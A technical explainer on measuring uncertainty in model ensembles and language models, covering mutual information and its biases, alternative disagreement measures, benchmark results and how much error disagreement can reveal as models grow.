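A common correction multiplies the estimated mutual information by M/(M − 1), often written S/(S − 1) for S samples. The variance of M independent draws around their own mean is on average (M − 1)/M of the true variance, and mutual information behaves like a variance when the members' predictions are close together. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore use the factor to compare ensembles of different sizes, although they note that their members are not generally independent draws from one distribution. In the lesion example, the corrected averages are 0.495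 for two models and 0.507 for four.

Christensen and colleagues point out that no single factor is right for the KL divergence in general, and use a jackknife instead. This recomputes total uncertainty with each member left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias:

corrected total = M × H(p̄) − ((M − 1)/M) × Σ_i H(p̄ without member i)

Subtracting the expected member entropy gives the corrected mutual information without running the models again. For four models in the lesion example, its average is 0.511, which is no better than the simple factor.

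Neither correction is reliable for a single input. Multiplying B's mutual information by 4/3 gives 0.660, and adding the expected member entropy brings the total to 0.858, which exceeds the maximum entropy for two classes. If every input has the same number of members, the factor doesn't change how the inputs rank. It is mainly useful for comparing averages from ensembles of different sizes.

The bias is large enough to matter in practice. In their supplement, Wimmer and colleagues compare ten-member ensembles with all the five-member ensembles that can be formed from them, with uncertainty scaled so that the maximum for ten classes is 1. For a deep ensemble trained on all of CIFAR-10, mutual information was 0.0585 with five members and 0.0706 with ten, while expected member entropy barely changed (0.0480 and 0.0482). Applying the correction factor to mutual information gives 0.073 and 0.078,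 which removes much of the gap but not all. Wimmer and colleagues call their results quite robust to ensemble size, which is fair for the overall patterns they studied, but a threshold chosen with ten members would still be wrong for five.

Mutual information also has an upper limit, as Christensen and colleagues show. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller. With five members, it can therefore reach at most 70% of the maximum for ten classes. In one of Wimmer and colleagues' tests, which used a Laplace approximation trained on 1% of a set of handwritten digits, mutual information averaged 58% of that maximum with five members and 77% with ten.

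Small ensembles also miss rare disagreement. Suppose one plausible model in twenty gives a lesion a probability of 1 of being malignant, and the other nineteen give it 0. The average prediction is 0.05, and the total uncertainty of 0.199 nats is all disagreement. In a four-member ensemble with the same average, disagreement is greatest when the members predict 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and the mutual information is then only 0.073 nats. The remaining 0.125 nats appears as expected member entropy, which a user would attribute to noise.

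Christensen and colleagues proved this kind of limit for two classes, and their simulations supported it for more than two. They suggest that the limit partly explains why measured disagreement shrinks in ensembles of larger networks, whose members are more confident. In their experiments, mutual information's share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% with the largest networks and rose when they added members to the ensemble.

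### Deriving the measure from the decision

Nothing so far explains why uncertainty should be an entropy and not, say, a variance. Bickford Smith and colleagues answer this in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* by starting from the decision that the prediction will inform. Let ℓ(a, z) be the loss from taking action a when the truth is z. Someone who believes a predictive distribution p will take the action with the lowest expected loss, and the loss they still expect is their uncertainty:

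h(p) = the minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p

If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is

E[(a − z)²] = (a − mean of p)² + variance of p

The best choice is the mean, and the variance remains. If the action is to report a whole distribution a and the loss is −ln a(z), the expected loss is

E[−ln a(z)] = H(p) + KL(p‖a)

The best report is p itself, and the entropy remains.

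A measure of disagreement is h for the average prediction minus the mean of h over the members. With logarithmic loss, this is mutual information. With squared loss and a binary outcome coded as 0 or 1, it is p̄(1 − p̄) minus the mean of p_m(1 − p_m), which equals the variance of the members' probabilities. For B, this variance is 0.25 − 0.0475 = 0.2025.

Average confidence can be written in the same form. If the user must name one class and loses 1 when that class is wrong, h is 1 minus the largest probability. On B, the user expects an error rate of 0.5 using the average prediction but only 0.05 if they know which members are right, a difference of 0.45. This difference is 0 whenever all members prefer the same class, even if their probabilities of malignancy range from 0.6 to 0.9.

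In medical decisions, some mistakes are usually worse than others. Suppose that an unnecessary biopsy counts as a loss of 1 and a missed malignant lesion as a loss of 10. Going by the average prediction for B, a doctor should order the biopsy, with an expected loss of 0.5. A doctor who knew which members were right would order it when the probability was 0.95, with an expected loss of 0.05, and skip it when the probability was 0.05, with an expected loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. These two losses average 0.275, so settling the disagreement would reduce the expected loss by 0.225 per lesion. Mutual information doesn't measure this reduction, because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

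Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that people making different decisions shouldn't necessarily use the same measure. They also stress that h is an expectation under the model's own beliefs and doesn't show whether those beliefs are true. Alamri and colleagues include a comparison with the true distribution. With logarithmic loss, they split the expected loss into mutual information, expected member entropy and a bias, which is the KL divergence from the average prediction to the true distribution. If only 1% of lesions like C are malignant, the bias on C is 4.5 nats, while the mutual information is 0 and the expected member entropy is 0.056. But nobody can compute the bias without knowing the true distribution, so it can't serve as a warning.

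### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

The person in the earlier coin example who considers every bias equally likely seems to know nothing about the coin. Their total uncertainty is 0.693 and the mean entropy over all the biases is exactly 0.5, so their mutual information is only 0.193, less than half of B's 0.495. The highest mutual information, 0.693, belongs to someone who has ruled out every possibility except a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, but doesn't know which it is.

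Wimmer and colleagues use this comparison as their main argument that mutual information is the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. They say the right measure should be highest for the uniform belief, and that mutual information is better described as measuring "divergence or conflict" than ignorance.

They also object that mutual information changes when beliefs shift without becoming wider. A uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 is as wide as one between 0.45 and 0.85, but the second has higher mutual information. They report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, a much smaller difference. The effect is stronger near 0 and 1, as in Jain and Bates's formula.

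Wimmer and colleagues also mistakenly claim that mutual information can fail to rise when beliefs spread out around an unchanged mean, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this. Such a spread leaves the average prediction, and therefore total uncertainty, unchanged. Because entropy is concave, the spread cannot raise the expected member entropy, so mutual information cannot fall. Wimmer and colleagues' example doesn't test the claim because it compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

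This also matters for their main argument. Moving all the weight of the uniform belief to 0 and 1, half to each, spreads the belief out but keeps its mean at 0.5. A measure that always rises when a belief is spread out around the same mean must therefore score the belief that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed above the uniform one. No measure can both have that property and reach its maximum at the uniform belief, so a user has to decide whether the measure should reflect how far apart the plausible models are or how few of them the data have ruled out.

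Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the sum is more serious in practice. Before a learner has seen any data, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the difference between them, aleatoric uncertainty, would have to be 0 even when the outcome is noisy. The standard measures avoid this contradiction only because mutual information starts below its maximum, so expected member entropy includes some of the learner's ignorance. The supplement's tables show this effect for ten-member deep ensembles on CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, expected member entropy fell from 0.710 with 1% of the training images to 0.048 with all of them, although the images were no less noisy in the larger sample. Mutual information rose from 0.232 to 0.332 when the training set grew from 1% to 2%, before falling to 0.071.

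Alamri and colleagues reply that uncertainty measures follow from the choice of loss and don't need separate axioms. Under logarithmic loss, disagreement means distance from the average prediction, and two beliefs at opposite extremes are as far from their average as possible. The uniform belief puts most of its weight on predictions near the average, so it scores lower. Sensitivity to location also comes from the loss, because logarithmic loss in effect measures distance in log-odds, where moving from 0.01 to 0.05 is a bigger step than moving from 0.50 to 0.54. In their view, a measure that doesn't depend on location requires a different loss.

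This is a good defence of mutual information as a measure of disagreement, and Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics. But it doesn't justify reading a low value as a sign of knowledge. A rule that accepted every prediction with a mutual information below 0.2 would accept one from the person who knows nothing about the coin. Total uncertainty would be high in that case, so a user should look at both numbers.

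### Alternative measures

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that using the average prediction as the reference point treats it as the truth, even though it may match no plausible model, as on B. They instead compare the members with one another, taking the mean of KL(p_m‖p_n) over all pairs. This mean equals the mutual information plus the mean divergence from the average to each member, so on B it is 0.495 + 0.830 = 1.325. Alamri and colleagues show that it is about twice the mutual information when the members' predictions are close together. It becomes infinite if one member gives probability 0 to a class to which another gives a positive probability.

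*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by two choices: which model makes the prediction, and which stands in for the unknown true model. Each can be a single chosen model, the average over models, or a model drawn at random from the posterior, which gives nine combinations. Mutual information is the case where a random model predicts and the average stands in for the truth. If the average fills both roles, epistemic uncertainty is 0 by definition, and all the disagreement counts as aleatoric. Deploying the whole ensemble as one predictor is close to that case. Someone who does this can still compute the disagreement, but whether they call it epistemic depends on what they choose to count as the model.

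Sale and colleagues proposed variance-based measures in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and applied the idea to each class separately in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). The variance of a class's probability doesn't depend on where the predictions lie, which answers the objection about location. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* claims that the class-by-class version avoids all the violations it lists, including not being highest under complete ignorance. That claim cannot be right, because the uniform belief, which represents complete ignorance, has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083), while B has a variance of 0.2025.

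The earlier *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) uses the distance between distributions instead of entropy. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the distance from the members' predictions to the nearest case where all members agree. For two classes and absolute distance, this is the mean distance of the members' predictions from their median.

Credal measures do not use weights. A credal set contains every distribution that the user considers possible, without saying which is more likely. With two classes, it can be the interval from the lowest to the highest probability of one class, and the interval's width is one measure of ignorance.

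| Measure | Input B | Uniform belief | Half at 0, half at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.495 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Mean pairwise KL (nats) | 1.325 | 0.500 | infinite |
| Variance of the probability | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Mean distance from the median | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Width of the interval | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

Width is the only measure that is higher for the uniform belief than for B, but it is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Four predictions drawn from the uniform belief span only 0.6 on average, although the full width is 1. A single badly trained member can also widen the interval.

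*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) uses the size of the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the belief. This matches the idea of ignorance more closely, but the measure can be 0 even when the belief is split between different predictions. For example, if half the weight is at 0 and half is at 1, the measure is 0 because two points have no length.

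For most ensembles of five or ten networks, mutual information is a sensible first choice. It is always finite, needs no extra settings, and has a clear meaning under logarithmic loss. The alternatives cannot recover information that the members lack, and all of them are 0 on C.

### Which classes the members disagree about

With more than two classes, a single number hides where the disagreement lies. A mutual information of 0.3 may mean that the members can't decide between two harmless kinds of mole, or between a mole and a melanoma. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split the score into one contribution per class:

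C_k = (variance of the members' probabilities for class k) / (2 × their mean)

The formula comes from a quadratic approximation to the entropy around the average prediction. The linear terms vanish because the members' deviations from their average sum to 0. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, and entropy has no terms that mix classes, so the expected member entropy is roughly the total uncertainty minus the sum of the C_k. That sum therefore approximates the mutual information.

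On B, both classes have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2025. Each class contributes 0.2025, so the sum is 0.405, 18% below the exact 0.495. Toure and Stephens compute the variance with a divisor of M − 1 instead of M, which raises the sum to 0.54. The approximation is poor here because the members' predictions are far apart.

Dividing by the mean gives more weight to rare classes. A class whose average probability is 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the members disagree, so it tends to add little to a score based on raw variance. Suppose four members give melanoma probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. The mean is 0.03 and the variance is 0.0012, so melanoma contributes 0.020. The same variance in a class with a mean of 0.47 would contribute 0.0013. Toure and Stephens point out that the score is useful here because of the dependence on location that Wimmer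 and colleagues criticise.

Mutual information can also be split exactly by class, with class k contributing the mean of p_k ln(p_k/p̄_k). This gives 0.247 for each class on B and 0.016 for melanoma. Toure and Stephens prefer their approximation, C_k, because the exact term shrinks towards 0 for very rare classes. However, C_k can be far larger than the class's true share. If one member in a hundred gives melanoma a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, C_k is 0.495 and the exact contribution is 0.046. In such cases C_k deliberately gives extra weight to rare classes, which a clinic may want, but it no longer splits the mutual information by class.

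Toure and Stephens check for a poor approximation by comparing the next term of the expansion, which depends on how skewed the members' predictions are, with C_k. They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. With variances divided by M, the melanoma example gives 0.44, so the check correctly flags it. On B the ratio is 0 because the predictions lie symmetrically around their mean, so the check misses the 18% error. The exact split needs only the same member probabilities, so an engineer can compute it alongside the approximation and see where the two differ.

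## Testing whether the measures identify wrong predictions

Every measure of disagreement is 0 on input C, where all the members make the same mistake. No calculation on the members' outputs can show how common such inputs are, so a practitioner needs test inputs with known labels.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives the formal reason. Total uncertainty is the loss expected under the model's own beliefs, and the actual loss can be far higher, as on C. For someone who believes the posterior, total uncertainty is the best estimate of the coming loss (judged by squared error), and expected member entropy is the best estimate of the noise in the outcome. Neither estimate is guaranteed to be accurate, because both are calculated from the beliefs being questioned.

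Average confidence has the same weakness. An average of 0.95 over 1,000 lesions implies about 50 mistakes, but only biopsies can show whether the model made 50 or 200.

### What each test measures

Suppose a classifier misclassifies two of ten lesions, and a user ranks all ten from most to least uncertain. The two errors rank first and fifth.

The usual summary of such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the proportion of pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction in which the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. Here the first error ranks above all eight correct predictions and the second above five of them, so the wrong prediction ranks higher in 13 of the 16 pairs and the AUROC is 0.81. A random order gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order and does not measure how many errors there are, so a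 poor classifier whose mistakes are easy to spot can score higher than a good one.

A risk-coverage curve does take the number of errors into account. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. When the system answers all ten lesions, the risk is 2 in 10. Withholding the most uncertain prediction, which was wrong, lowers the risk to 1 in 9. Withholding the next three, which were correct, raises it to 1 in 6, and withholding the fifth, which was wrong, lowers it to 0. The average risk over the ten levels of coverage is 0.075, compared with 0.031 for a perfect order and 0.2 for a random one. Some papers plot accuracy instead of risk, so that higher is better. Either way, a more accurate classifier usually gets a better score even if its uncertainty is no more informative.

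To test out-of-distribution detection, a practitioner mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and calculates the AUROC for telling them apart. This is the standard test for mutual information, which should be higher on unfamiliar inputs. The test doesn't measure whether predictions are wrong, since a classifier can label a blurred photograph correctly and a sharp one incorrectly. The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the practitioner chooses.

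If several people have labelled each input, the entropy of their labels gives a reference for aleatoric uncertainty. Expected member entropy should correlate strongly with it, and mutual information only weakly. But this reference can be too low. Dermatologists may all call a certain kind of lesion benign when a third of such lesions are malignant, and the entropy of their labels would then be zero.

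Calibration needs a separate test. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If 80% of lesions are benign, a classifier that gives every lesion a 0.8 probability of being benign has an ECE of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every lesion the same uncertainty. A low ECE therefore doesn't mean that a user can tell which predictions are wrong. ECE also applies only to probabilities, so it can assess average confidence but not mutual information.

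### Nineteen methods on the same images

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran all these tests on nineteen methods, including deep ensembles of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and the Laplace approximation. They tested all nineteen on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet, where one method was too unstable to train. On ImageNet, every method used the same network architecture. For methods that produce several predictions per input, they tried up to fourteen ways of reducing those predictions to a single score and reported the best.

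On ImageNet, most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary single network at predicting which answers were wrong. The single network's score uses only its own probabilities, without any disagreement between models, so the extra models added little. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better. But their classifications were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy. Few methods beat the single network on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

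The methods ranked in a different order on calibration. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling were no better than the single network at ranking errors, but they had a much lower ECE. Both use separate validation data to adjust their probabilities.

The benchmark's best-known result is that test images rank in nearly the same order whether they are sorted by estimated aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. For the twelve methods that can separate the two, Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between expected member entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information (the epistemic estimate). It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

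Some of this correlation is inevitable because of the data. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so models are trained on fewer of them and should be epistemically uncertain about them too. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced expected member entropy with the entropy of human labels and correlated that with a closely related measure of disagreement. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the rest of the original correlation comes from the way the formulas split the uncertainty.

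The disagreement measure's correlation with the true ambiguity of the images is probably higher than 0.45, and could be much higher, because human labels measure ambiguity only roughly, which lowers any correlation with them. Even the score from each method that best tracked human labels generally reached a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46, so the disagreement measure tracked them about as well as anything in the benchmark.

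Mucsányi and colleagues also found two useful scores with a rank correlation of only 0.15. One came from the ordinary network's prediction. The other, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. It was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and its advantage vanished when the corruption was one level stronger. Wimmer and colleagues' results showed that expected member entropy includes some of the models' ignorance, so the standard formulas probably do add to the correlation, but how much is unclear.

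Mutual information, the standard epistemic measure, did poorly even at detecting corrupted photographs, the task it is meant for. The best ensemble method for this task had several heads on a shared backbone. When Mucsányi and colleagues scored it with mutual information instead of its best-performing score, it did no better than the single network.

Results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on another. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. The AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed on ImageNet as corruption cut accuracy to below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy. A practitioner therefore needs to repeat the tests on data from the intended use.

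### How the task and the measure change the ranking

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a benchmark of 23 methods with their library *probly*. The ImageNet tests again used one architecture, with three runs per method. For selective prediction, they ranked inputs by total uncertainty where a method defined it. For out-of-distribution detection, they used each method's epistemic measure, with photographs from other collections instead of corrupted photographs. The "near" collections resemble ImageNet more closely than the "far" ones, which contain textures, plants and animals.

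The table shows some of the results. The first column is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the other two are AUROCs, so higher is better in all three. The credal wrapper uses the range between the lowest and highest probabilities that the members of an ensemble assign to each class.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near out-of-distribution | Far out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
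| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| PostNet (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The deep ensemble scored highest on selective prediction, but only 0.008 above the single network. Averaging several networks usually makes predictions more accurate, which by itself raises this score, so the gain is not evidence that disagreement identified errors. The ensemble's lead was larger on far out-of-distribution images, at 0.041, but temperature scaling, which uses only one model, achieved more than half of that gain.

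A method can do well on one task and fail on another. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with separate heads on a shared backbone scored 0.994 for selective prediction, slightly above the single network's 0.993. The ensemble's AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images was about 0.50, no better than guessing.

The choice of measure also changes how the methods rank. Hofman and colleagues recalculated the results with disagreement measures based on squared error and on zero-one loss, which counts only whether the chosen class is right. On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, the deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.815 with mutual information and 0.753 with the zero-one measure. The Laplace approximation scored 0.799 and 0.777, so it beat the ensemble only with the zero-one measure. The zero-one measure does badly because it is 0 whenever all the members prefer the same class, as they do for most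 images, familiar or not.

In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet results, the choice of measure changed which of two methods did better at selective prediction, although they call the measures nearly interchangeable for this task. Switching from entropy to the zero-one measure lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, from 9.80 to 7.52 for the shared-backbone ensemble. The same switch raised it from 7.95 to 8.50 for Monte Carlo dropout.

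Their third task was active learning, in which a model starts with 1,000 labelled examples and repeatedly chooses 1,000 more to be labelled. The score is the average test accuracy over all rounds. On one tabular dataset, a deep ensemble scored 0.783 when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 by total uncertainty. A single network given random examples scored higher, at 0.875. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.843 with either measure, compared with 0.794 for the single network with random examples. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of that lead to the ensemble being a better classifier, because it was already well ahead with random examples. These results give little support to the idea that disagreement identifies the most useful examples to label, although they come from only a few datasets.

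Hofman and colleagues also tested the members more directly, on images that many people had labelled. They checked whether, for every class, the proportion of people who chose it fell between the lowest and highest probabilities given by ten members. The credal wrapper's ranges contained these human proportions for only 2.9% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23% of a set of MRI scans and 30% of synthetic images. The test is strict because an image fails if even one class is outside its range, and the human proportions are themselves estimates. But on the mouse-bone images, the members were often closer to one another than to the human proportions. Their range was only 0.14 wide on average, while the average prediction differed from the human proportions by 0.22 (half the sum of the absolute differences).

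### Whether one larger network does as well

A deep ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one of its members, so its better results might come from its size. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy.

Abe and colleagues first tested how disagreement changes on unfamiliar data. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities. As expected, the variance was higher on images from other collections, but the individual members were also less certain about those images. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same. The differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically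 significant. Disagreement therefore added little evidence that an image was unfamiliar once the members' own uncertainty was known.

This is a weakness of deep ensembles more than of disagreement in general. In a simpler model that allows exact Bayesian inference, Abe and colleagues found that the posterior variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even when the noise level was the same. They suggest that users should not treat ensemble members as true posterior samples.

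Their paper also clarifies what the variance measures. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, which counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For any input,

mean Brier score of the members − Brier score of the average prediction = variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes

On input B, the members' mean score is 0.905 and the average prediction scores 0.5. The difference of 0.405 is the sum of the variances for the two classes, 0.2025 each, whichever label is correct. The total variance therefore equals the improvement from averaging and need not indicate whether the average is right. On C, averaging brings no improvement, and the average prediction scores 1.96, where the worst possible score is 2.

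Abe and colleagues tested whether an ensemble offers something that a larger network cannot by checking whether the two improve different predictions. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as for two ensembles of matching accuracy. Ensembles were also no more accurate on unfamiliar data than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar data.

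The benchmarks by Mucsányi and colleagues and by Hofman and colleagues both compare ensembles with a single network of the members' own size, so the deep ensemble's lead in the table could come from extra capacity rather than disagreement. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single larger one to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. But their results mean that a practitioner who wants to attribute an improvement to disagreement should include a larger network in the comparison.

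### Detecting errors in language models

The same tests apply to language models, but the practitioner first has to decide which answers count as the same. To calculate semantic entropy, the practitioner draws several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Self-consistency uses the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Both methods usually draw all the answers from one model rather than comparing plausible models.

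*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well such scores work after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The study put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The base models each gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The tuned models each gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

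These ratios overstate the effect on selective prediction, because the tuned models also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many correct answers above the threshold. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, 3% to 4% of the accepted answers would have been wrong with the base models and 11% to 26% with the tuned ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives both 1,768 and 924 as the number of confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B, but the effect is in the same direction with either count.

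Sampling more answers rarely exposed these errors. Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers, with some randomness, for each confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the tuned models kept giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on tuned ones, barely better than chance. Self-consistency was also weak. On one tuned model, filtering by agreement among ten answers removed 22 of 324 confident errors while keeping 97.4% of the correct answers.

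The increase began early in post-training. In a family of 8-billion-parameter models with published intermediate versions, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences and 852 after reinforcement learning. A test on the base model would therefore be a poor guide to the version that users receive.

Comparing answers from separately trained models could reveal an error that one model always repeats, but only if the others don't make the same mistake. With any score, it helps to calculate the AUROC on all answers and again on those above the confidence threshold, because a score may separate low-confidence errors from high-confidence correct answers very well and still fail to identify errors among the answers the system would accept.

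## Errors that all the models share

All four members classify input C, a benign lesion, as malignant. Adding more members obtained in the same way would probably not reveal this shared error.

### How members come to share an error

The simplest cause is a model family too limited to express the truth. Suppose an outcome equals x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and every model is a straight line. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3. As data accumulate, all the models approach this line and their disagreement falls to 0, but at x = 0 they are all wrong by 1/3.

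A flexible family of models does not help if they all learn from the same mislabelled examples. The data can also contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label during training but not in later use. If a clinic places a ruler only beside malignant lesions, a network can reach high accuracy by detecting rulers.

The training procedure can also cause shared errors in two ways. Models that start from the same partly trained network inherit its mistakes, and later training may not undo them. The training objective may also have only one solution, in which case every successful run ends with the same predictions.

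Members can also all give 0.5 to a lesion that a better model could classify. The user can still tell from the low average confidence that the prediction is uncertain, which isn't possible on C.

### Visible and invisible loss

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the members' error their disagreement reveals. They used logarithmic loss, which is −ln p_m(y) for member m when the outcome is y. If outcomes follow the true distribution p, its expected value is

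H(p) + KL(p‖p_m)

The first term is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. The second is the member's reducible loss, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat as its true epistemic uncertainty. This requires the models to be calibrated, so they checked whether adjusting the predictions, without using the text again, would lower the loss. It lowered the loss by less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss for models they trained themselves, and by less than 0.34% of the total loss for 45 public models.

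Pooling the members' predictions recovers some of the reducible loss. Adding and subtracting the pool's loss gives

members' mean loss − irreducible loss = (members' mean loss − pool's loss) + (pool's loss − irreducible loss)

The first bracket is the spread, or visible part. The second is the invisible part, which remains after pooling.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly use a geometric pool, which multiplies the members' probabilities instead of adding them:

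g(y) = (1/Z) × [p₁(y) × … × p_M(y)]^(1/M)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking −ln of both sides gives

−ln g(y) = mean of the members' −ln p_m(y) + ln Z

The pool's loss is therefore lower than the members' mean loss by −ln Z for every possible outcome. This difference is the spread on that input, and computing it doesn't require knowing the outcome. It is 0 when the members agree and positive otherwise.

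On input B, the geometric pool gives 0.5 and the spread is 0.830 nats. If half of all lesions like B are malignant, the members' mean reducible loss is also 0.830 nats, so all of it is visible. If all such lesions are malignant, the mean reducible loss is 1.523 nats, of which 0.693 is invisible. On C, the reducible loss is the bias of 4.5 nats calculated earlier, all of which is invisible.

The part of the error that disagreement doesn't reveal therefore depends on the truth, which can't be determined from the members' predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate this part mainly to the limited capacity of the model family, but it also includes errors from shared data and imperfect training.

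### How both parts change with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the two parts from 72 comparisons of public language models, with up to 671 billion parameters per member, and from small models of their own that predict text one character at a time. They tested the public models on web text collected in August 2026, to reduce overlap with the training data. Both parts shrank approximately as power laws in the number of parameters N:

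spread ≈ c × N^(−γ)

invisible loss ≈ A × N^(−α)

In all six families for which they fitted both laws, the invisible loss fell faster than the spread. The exponent α for the invisible loss ranged from 0.170 to 0.326, and the exponent γ for the spread ranged from 0.082 to 0.200. In the Delphi family, multiplying the number of parameters by ten leaves 63% of the spread and 47% of the invisible loss.

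The visible fraction, which is the spread divided by the members' total reducible loss, therefore rises with size. The table shows four families whose members differ only in their seeds. Spread is in nats per byte of text, corrected for the number of members.

| Family | Parameters | Spread | Visible fraction | γ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.042 to 0.030 | 10.0% to 11.7% | 0.200 | 0.285 |
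| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.28 billion | 0.034 to 0.021 | 9.5% to 11.8% | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.28 billion | 0.027 to 0.020 | 9.5% to 11.6% | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.031 to 0.016 | 9.3% to 14.4% | 0.200 | 0.326 |

The fractions depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The table assumes 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss that any tested model achieved. The true value cannot be higher, so the fractions in the table are upper estimates. The best fit was 0.317, and the lowest value that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered plausible was 0.260. With 0.260, Delphi's visible fraction rises only from 7.6% to 8.7%. With an irreducible loss of 0, it would fall from 4.6% to 3.6%, but text would have to be perfectly predictable. For the public families, the trend reverses only if the irreducible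 loss is below 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. It is therefore fairly certain that the visible fraction rises, but not by how much.

Extending the fits to a trillion parameters gives visible fractions of 13% to 33%, or 10% to 42% across the plausible values of the irreducible loss. This is a long extrapolation, and the form of the laws is uncertain. A single power law for the total reducible loss fits the data about as well as separate laws for its two parts. But if the total kept falling faster than the spread, the visible fraction would eventually exceed 100%, so the laws for the total and the spread cannot both hold indefinitely.

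More training data had little effect on the spread. In the character models, the spread changed little after about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. As models grew, the spread fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. It was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

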